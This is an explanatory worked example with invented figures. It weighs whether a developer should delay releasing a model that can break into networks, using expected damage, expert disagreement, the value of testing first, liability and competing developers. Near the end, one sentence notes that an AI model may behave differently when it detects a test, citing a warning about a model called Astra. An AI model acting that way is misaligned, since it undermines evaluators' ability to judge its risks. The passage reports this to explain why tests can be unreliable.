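In this example with invented figures, a developer plans to let anyone download a new model that can break into well-defended networks. The developer fears an attack that would do $100 billion of damage. Expert estimates of its probability differ by a factor of 100, from 0.01% to 1%. A three-month delay would give companies time to fix their systems and would cut the probability by 80%. It would also cost $120 million in lost benefits, at $40 million a month.

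The delay is worthwhile if the damage it prevents, on average, is greater than its cost:

*0.8 × p × $100 billion > $120 million*

where *p* is the probability of the attack without a delay. This holds when *p* is above 0.15%. The experts' range includes values on both sides of that figure, so in this case the hazard alone doesn't settle the question. The next table shows how the answer changes with the cost of the delay.

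| Cost of the delay | If *p* is 0.01% (delay prevents $8 million) | If *p* is 0.1% (delay prevents $80 million) | If *p* is 1% (delay prevents $800 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Delay | Delay | Delay |
| $120 million | Release | Release | Delay |
| $1 billion | Release | Release | Release |

In the top row, the developer should delay no matter which expert is right, so arguing about the probability would waste time. The same is true of a $120 million delay if the attack could do $10 trillion of damage, because the delay would then be worthwhile at any probability above 0.0015%, which is lower than any of the experts' estimates. In the bottom row, the delay is too expensive even at the highest estimate, so the developer should look for a cheaper precaution, such as letting only security companies use the model at first.

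The middle row is harder. It is tempting to split the difference and use 0.1%, which is ten times the lowest estimate and a tenth of the highest, and which favours release. But the expected damage depends on the *average* probability, and the high estimates pull the average up. If the true value is equally likely to be anywhere in the range on a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.01% to 0.1% counts as the same distance as going from 0.1% to 1%, the average is:

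*(1% − 0.01%) / ln(100) ≈ 0.21%*

That is above 0.15%, so the developer should delay. The expected damage prevented is about $172 million, not far above the cost, so a slightly different range would reverse the answer.

When the answer is this close, it may be better to spend a little time finding out more. In a simpler version of the problem, there is an 80% chance that *p* is 0.01% and a 20% chance that it is 1%. The average is again about 0.21%, and delaying for three months has a net benefit of about $46 million compared with releasing at once. Alternatively, the developer could spend one month, at a cost of $40 million, on a test that shows which value is right. It would then add the three-month delay only if the probability turned out to be high:

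*0.2 × ($800 million − $120 million) − $40 million = $96 million*

Testing first has about twice the net benefit of delaying straight away, as long as the test is reliable. If the test missed the high value half the time, the net benefit of testing first would fall to $28 million, and the developer would do better to delay without testing. A test of an AI model may be unreliable because the model could behave differently when it detects the test. The UK AI Security Institute gave this warning about its own results for Astra.

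These calculations count everybody's losses, but the developer may not. If a court would make the developer pay only $1 billion of the damage, a delay would save it at most 0.8 × 1% × $1 billion, or $8 million. If it bore the whole $120 million cost of the delay, it would therefore release the model even if it believed the highest estimate. That is a reason for somebody else to make the decision, or at least check it.

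A delay also prevents less damage if another company is about to release a similar model, because criminals can use that one instead. The first developer's delay might then cut the probability of an attack by only 20%. At the average probability of 0.21%, it would prevent about $43 million of damage, less than its $120 million cost. The second developer could make the same calculation about the first, and both would release. If a rule made both of them wait, the reduction could return to 80%, and the $172 million in prevented damage would justify two delays at $80 million each but not at $120 million each.
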